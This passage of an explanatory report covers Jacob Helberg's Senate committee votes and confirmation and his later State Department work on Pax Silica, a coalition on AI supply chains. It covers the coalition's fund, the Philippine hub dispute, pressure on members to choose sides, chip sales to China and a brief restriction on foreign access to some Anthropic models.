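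Under Senate Rule XXVI, a majority of a committee's members must be present when it sends a nomination to the floor, and a voice vote leaves no proof that they were. Senators rarely objected on these grounds, and the last such objection in the Senate's published precedents dates from 1987. But many nominees were now on one list, and the Congressional Research Service noted that a successful objection to one might stop the entire list.

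Republicans therefore raised the objection themselves before Democrats could. According to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), the presiding officer upheld a point of order (a formal claim that a rule has been broken) on 9 September that Helberg and others were "not properly reported". The U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Activity* (2025) lists 22 nominations sent back to the Foreign Relations Committee that day, including Helberg's. Quiñones (2025), in *Republicans return NOAA, United Nations picks to committee*, attributed the move to Republican leaders, who feared that Democrats would use the rule in retaliation. Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Aims to Speed UN Pick Waltz, Attorney Confirmations* (2025) called the repeat ballots "do-over votes".

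Low attendance in June may have been a defect in Helberg's case. The transcript lists 11 of the committee's 22 members as present, one short of a majority. However, these lists are not fully reliable, because Senator David McCormick answered the roll call in September but was not on that day's list. The *Daily Digest* summary of the presiding officer's ruling does not specify the fault. The other common problem, relying on absent senators' proxy votes, probably did not affect Helberg, since the eight Republicans listed as present outnumbered the five recorded opponents.

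When the committee met again on 17 September, Risch and Shaheen explained the repeat votes differently. Risch treated them as a procedural matter and said he hoped not to "run into trouble with the Parliamentarian again", referring to the official who advises on Senate rules. In a written statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Business Meeting* (2025) for that day, Shaheen said the reason was that "Republicans want a foolproof plan to push through more nominees on the floor". She argued that the rule change was unnecessary because the Senate had already confirmed more nominees than at the same point in Biden's first year. Both explanations can be true, since the June vote was open to challenge but Republicans had little reason to repair it until they wanted to move nominees in bulk.

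This time the committee held a roll-call vote, approving Helberg and twelve others en bloc by 12 votes to 9. Shaheen voted with the Republicans, and no yes votes were cast by proxy. Coons and Jacky Rosen voted against the group but then asked to be recorded in favour of certain nominees, including Helberg, which would make the count for him alone 14 to 7. Coons had raised recusal in June but evidently did not think the investments disqualified Helberg.

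### The confirmation vote

The Senate confirmed Helberg on 7 October 2025 by 51 votes to 47. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2025) shows that the same vote confirmed 107 nominations, including those of federal prosecutors, a mine safety official and the former American football player Herschel Walker as ambassador to the Bahamas. Fifty-one Republicans voted yes and two did not vote, while every Democrat and both independents voted no.

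The floor vote reflected more than senators' views of Helberg himself. Shaheen, Coons and Rosen voted no, though all three had supported him in committee three weeks earlier. Quiñones (2025) noted in *Senate confirms package of energy, environment nominees* that other nominees on the list had also lost their earlier Democratic support.

On 17 September the Foreign Relations Committee approved four career diplomats, the nominees for Thailand, Kazakhstan, Jordan and Bahrain, by 21 votes to 0, with all ten of its Democrats in favour. In October all ten Democrats voted against the list that included these four nominees and Helberg.

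## What has he done in office with technology diplomacy?

Two months after the Senate confirmed him, Helberg launched Pax Silica, a coalition of governments that want to make the supply chains behind AI less dependent on China. He had told the Foreign Relations Committee that he would build a secure technology supply chain around "flagship projects", and Pax Silica follows that plan. Its membership has grown much faster than its number of working projects.

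### The offices under him

In April 2025, before Helberg's hearing, the State Department moved its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy under the Under Secretary for Economic Growth. According to Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025), the bureau had helped expose Chinese hacking of American infrastructure and had worked on international agreements against spyware. It had reported to the deputy secretary, and Cybersecurity Dive called the move a demotion that alarmed experts and former officials. The bureau did drop a level, but it now sits beside the department's economic staff, which suits the argument of Helberg's book about control of the internet's equipment.

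For most of Helberg's first year, the bureau had no confirmed leader. Its first ambassador, Nathaniel Fick, left in January 2025, and the Senate did not confirm a successor, Adam Cassady, until 7 August 2026. Cassady came from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. MeriTalk reported that the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm a package of more than 70 nominees that included him.

FedScoop reported that the reorganisation also abolished the separate office of the Secretary's science and technology adviser. In its notification to Congress, the State Department placed science, technology and health issues under Helberg's post, along with the bureau for global health security. A new bureau for emerging threats is not under his post, so he does not run all of the department's technology work.

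Helberg's post now goes by two names. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) listed him in February as Under Secretary for "Economic Growth, Energy, and Environment", while press reports and State Department announcements that year generally call him Under Secretary for Economic Affairs. A pending House bill would write the shorter title into law and make the under secretary responsible for technology policy and critical minerals.

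### What members of Pax Silica promise

Seven countries signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The text, which Japan published with Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), runs to about two pages. In it, the governments encourage partnerships on eight layers of the technology supply chain:

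- energy
- the refining and processing of minerals
- transport and logistics
- advanced manufacturing
- computing power and semiconductors
- communications networks
- frontier foundation models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems
- software applications and platforms

The signatories agree that they should reduce "excessive dependencies" and coordinate against dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices) and overcapacity (factories producing more than the market can absorb). They also favour cooperating to keep untrustworthy parties from controlling sensitive technology and infrastructure. They do not name China, though these are the usual Western complaints about Chinese trade. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology.

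None of this is binding. The governments "encourage", "support", "seek" and "intend", and they will act against unfair practices "as appropriate". They set no budget, deadline or penalty, and they do not bar one another from joining a rival group. They call trustworthy AI systems essential but set no standard for them.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that Pax Silica had always been about AI more than semiconductors, which the declaration mentions only once. It described the coalition as the front end of an effort to promote the American technology stack, the combination of chips, computing services, models and software that American companies sell. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* quotes Helberg calling the American AI Exports Program "the United States' signature AI diplomacy initiative", which supports that reading. A government that joins to depend less on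 Chinese suppliers may therefore come to depend more on American ones, a trade many would accept.

### The money behind it

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. The sum is small compared with the cost of a modern chip factory, so the outside money matters a great deal. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

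The clearest spending proposal is the "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. Software would compare shipping records with customs declarations and assess each shipment's risk, and qualifying cargo would move through faster. The department invited applications on 12 August for awards of up to $50 million and closed the competition eight days later. Bureaucracy Times reported that the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, which may be a clerical error. As of 17 November, it had not been able to confirm any awards.

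Other programmes involve larger sums. *State Department energy, environment official to testify* (Northey, 2026) mentioned a $12 billion minerals stockpile and a system of price floors that federal agencies had developed and were offering to allies. A price floor guarantees producers a minimum price, so that a flood of cheap Chinese supply cannot bankrupt a new mine. Helberg has promoted price floors abroad, but several agencies developed the system.

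### The planned hub in the Philippines

The Philippines joined Pax Silica on 17 April 2026, and the US and Philippine governments announced a 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City, north of Manila. The State Department called it the first "AI-native" industrial hub under Pax Silica. In August, Philippine trade officials said the hub would concentrate on advanced manufacturing and would not be limited to New Clark City.

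Supporters hope foreign investment will move the Philippines into more valuable parts of chip production. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. promised "quality jobs" in his State of the Nation address in July (Seth, 2026, *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*).

The dispute over sovereignty began on 18 May, when Helberg visited the site. Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency developing New Clark City, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for American personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said Manila had refused both. A week later Helberg denied that Washington had sought immunity. In a post on X, he complained that the reports took his comments out of context and said Washington wanted clear and stable legal rules for investors. A State Department spokesperson declined to explain why the two accounts differed.

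Helberg's denial was about immunity and did not settle whether Washington had asked for American law to apply. That is the larger question for the Philippines, which once hosted American bases on the same land. American jurisdiction would have been one way to give investors the predictable courts and contracts they want. Philippine officials have maintained that the hub will operate under Philippine law.

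Farmers' groups fear that the project will displace people and take agricultural land, and one called it a "massive sellout". A coalition of scientists and technologists objected that the Philippines might supply nickel, copper and cobalt while the profitable manufacturing stayed abroad. The Pax Silica declaration does not rule that out, so the outcome depends on the terms Manila negotiates. Trade undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo said foreign companies would have to pay for the social costs they caused, without extra subsidies.

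Opposition to the hub has continued. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people protested in November. Trump was visiting for a regional summit then, so the turnout reflected more than opposition to the hub. KAPATID, a group that supports political prisoners, reported 306 arrests in a single day. The hub was still a proposal.

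### From seven signatories to a demand to choose

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed in January 2026. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), a notice for a speech Helberg gave that month, counted them as the eighth and ninth members. India followed on 20 February. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway joined in the spring, and the European Union, Germany and Greece joined on 23 June.

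Helberg hosted the second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Representatives of 35 countries and regions attended, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties, including Kazakhstan, a possible source of critical minerals, and several Latin American countries. By August, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counted 25 signatories.

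The summit also produced the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text with 35 signatories. They committed to "pro-innovation" regulation of AI and to cooperation on chips, energy and minerals, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). They also agreed to make cross-border venture capital investment easier and to explore exporting AI technology together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the approach to regulation as putting growth ahead of strict rules.

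The statement is closer to Helberg's own politics than the founding declaration is. He opposed state AI laws before he took office, and since then he has said "We believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and promised to resist burdensome foreign regulation. The venture capital clause is also an example of broad policy that could benefit an official with holdings like his without requiring him to recuse himself.

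In July, China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The State Department then drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories that countries that joined the Chinese framework could not stay in the American one. Reuters obtained the draft and reported on it in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Kazakhstan was the only country then known to have joined both. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, also described the letter as a draft, so it is evidence that the department was preparing to impose the rule, not that it had done so.

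Such a letter would give a non-binding coalition its first hard condition of membership. The threat might not be very effective, because expelled members would lose little while the fund and the hubs remain mostly plans, and expelling Kazakhstan would push away a supplier of minerals the coalition was meant to secure. The threat also fits poorly with Helberg's earlier approach. He said "Shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies" after bringing Israel and Qatar into the same framework.

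Chinese state media called the draft coercive. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) quoted observers who predicted that the draft would split global supply chains. Beijing has an interest in making these criticisms because it is recruiting members too. But the cost is real for smaller countries that sell to both powers.

On 3 September, Vice President JD Vance and Secretary Rubio launched the Foundry School. Helberg called it "a Pax Silica initiative" in a post reproduced in *The State Department Just Started a "School." Except It Isn't a School* (Ashley, 2026). Stanford University is a partner, and *Stanford partners with Trump Administration for new manufacturing school* (Alderson, 2026) describes the Foundry School as a manufacturing school. Foreign ministries don't usually train factory workers, but a shortage of them could delay the factories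 Helberg wants to attract.

Helberg then convened a "Founders Retreat" in California, where ten governments endorsed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. They were the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, the first ten countries to sign the original declaration. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Bureaucracy Times noted that they did not specify how they would carry out these commitments or who would pay. No EU country was among the ten, and neither was the Philippines, which is supposed to host the flagship hub. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle".

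### Congress and the tariff problem

On 24 February 2026, Helberg was the only witness at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his work. He told members that the country controlling "the industrial foundation of artificial intelligence will lead the century". His three aims were to protect critical infrastructure, align market incentives and anti-dumping measures, and promote innovation-friendly AI policy. The quotation comes from Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* (2026).

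Northey reported that Helberg was also due to brief members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a closed session that week. A closed briefing can cover classified material, but outsiders get no transcript to compare with what he promised in June 2025. Senate appropriators have since called for a State Department strategy covering Pax Silica and foreign AI supply chains, in a statement accompanying their fiscal 2027 spending plans. Bureaucracy Times pointed out that this was committee guidance and not yet a legal reporting requirement.

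Legis1 saw the hearing's central tension as the administration courting allies while imposing tariffs on them and, in Denmark's case, demanding Greenland. Senators had raised the tariff problem before Helberg's confirmation, and he had answered that allies also felt threatened by China's trade practices. Events have partly supported his answer, since Sweden, Finland, Norway, Germany, Italy and the EU signed after the quarrel over Greenland. But the text requires almost nothing of them, so their signatures do not show that they would give up Chinese business at Washington's request. The debate over joining in the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, was about giving up such business, because officials and companies feared further limits on sales to China.

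The membership also has gaps. Canada attended the launch as a guest and has not signed. Taiwan, home to TSMC, has taken part without signing, so it remains formally outside a coalition for securing chips. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledged complaints that the coalition was unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, but still judged it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

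### Chips for China and models for allies

The administration's decisions on chips have not always matched the purpose of Helberg's coalition. In the week of the first summit, the US government announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an advanced AI processor, to China, a decision that was not Helberg's. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argued that the sale did not fit the stakes described at the summit.

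International Intrigue's *Behold Pax Silica* speculated that he might reconcile the two policies as ways to give the United States more leverage and China less. The White House wanted to keep China dependent on American chips, while Pax Silica would reduce American dependence on Chinese materials. But Chinese companies can use the chips to train better models while they remain dependent. If China is racing to build AGI, as Helberg told Reuters in 2024, the sales are very hard to defend. They also seem inconsistent with the August draft letter, since Reuters reported that the pressure on partners was meant to deny China resources for advanced AI.

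Allies lost access to some of the best American AI models in early June 2026, when the Commerce Department, citing unspecified national security grounds, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied, and access returned three weeks later. In an interview for *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026), Helberg defended the order, saying it was meant to prevent cyberattacks on vital systems in the United States and allied countries. He added that the administration had worked out a "sensible approach" to releasing the technology safely.

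His concern about cyberattacks was reasonable, and a three-week pause to assess a dangerous capability is a modest precaution, but he had tended to dismiss precautions of this kind as trepidation. In the same interview he contrasted China's state-led approach to AI with America's reliance on its "incredible companies", although the Commerce Department had just told one of those companies whom it could serve.

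The restriction also applied to foreigners in general, including citizens of countries that had signed the Pax Silica declaration. The June summit took place at about the time the order was ending, and Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, reported that Helberg promoted a shared international commitment on AI there. Governments were agreeing to expand access to AI just after Washington had shown that it could cut off that access without consulting them. Washington's ability to do so may matter more than anything in the declaration to a country deciding how far to rely on American AI.
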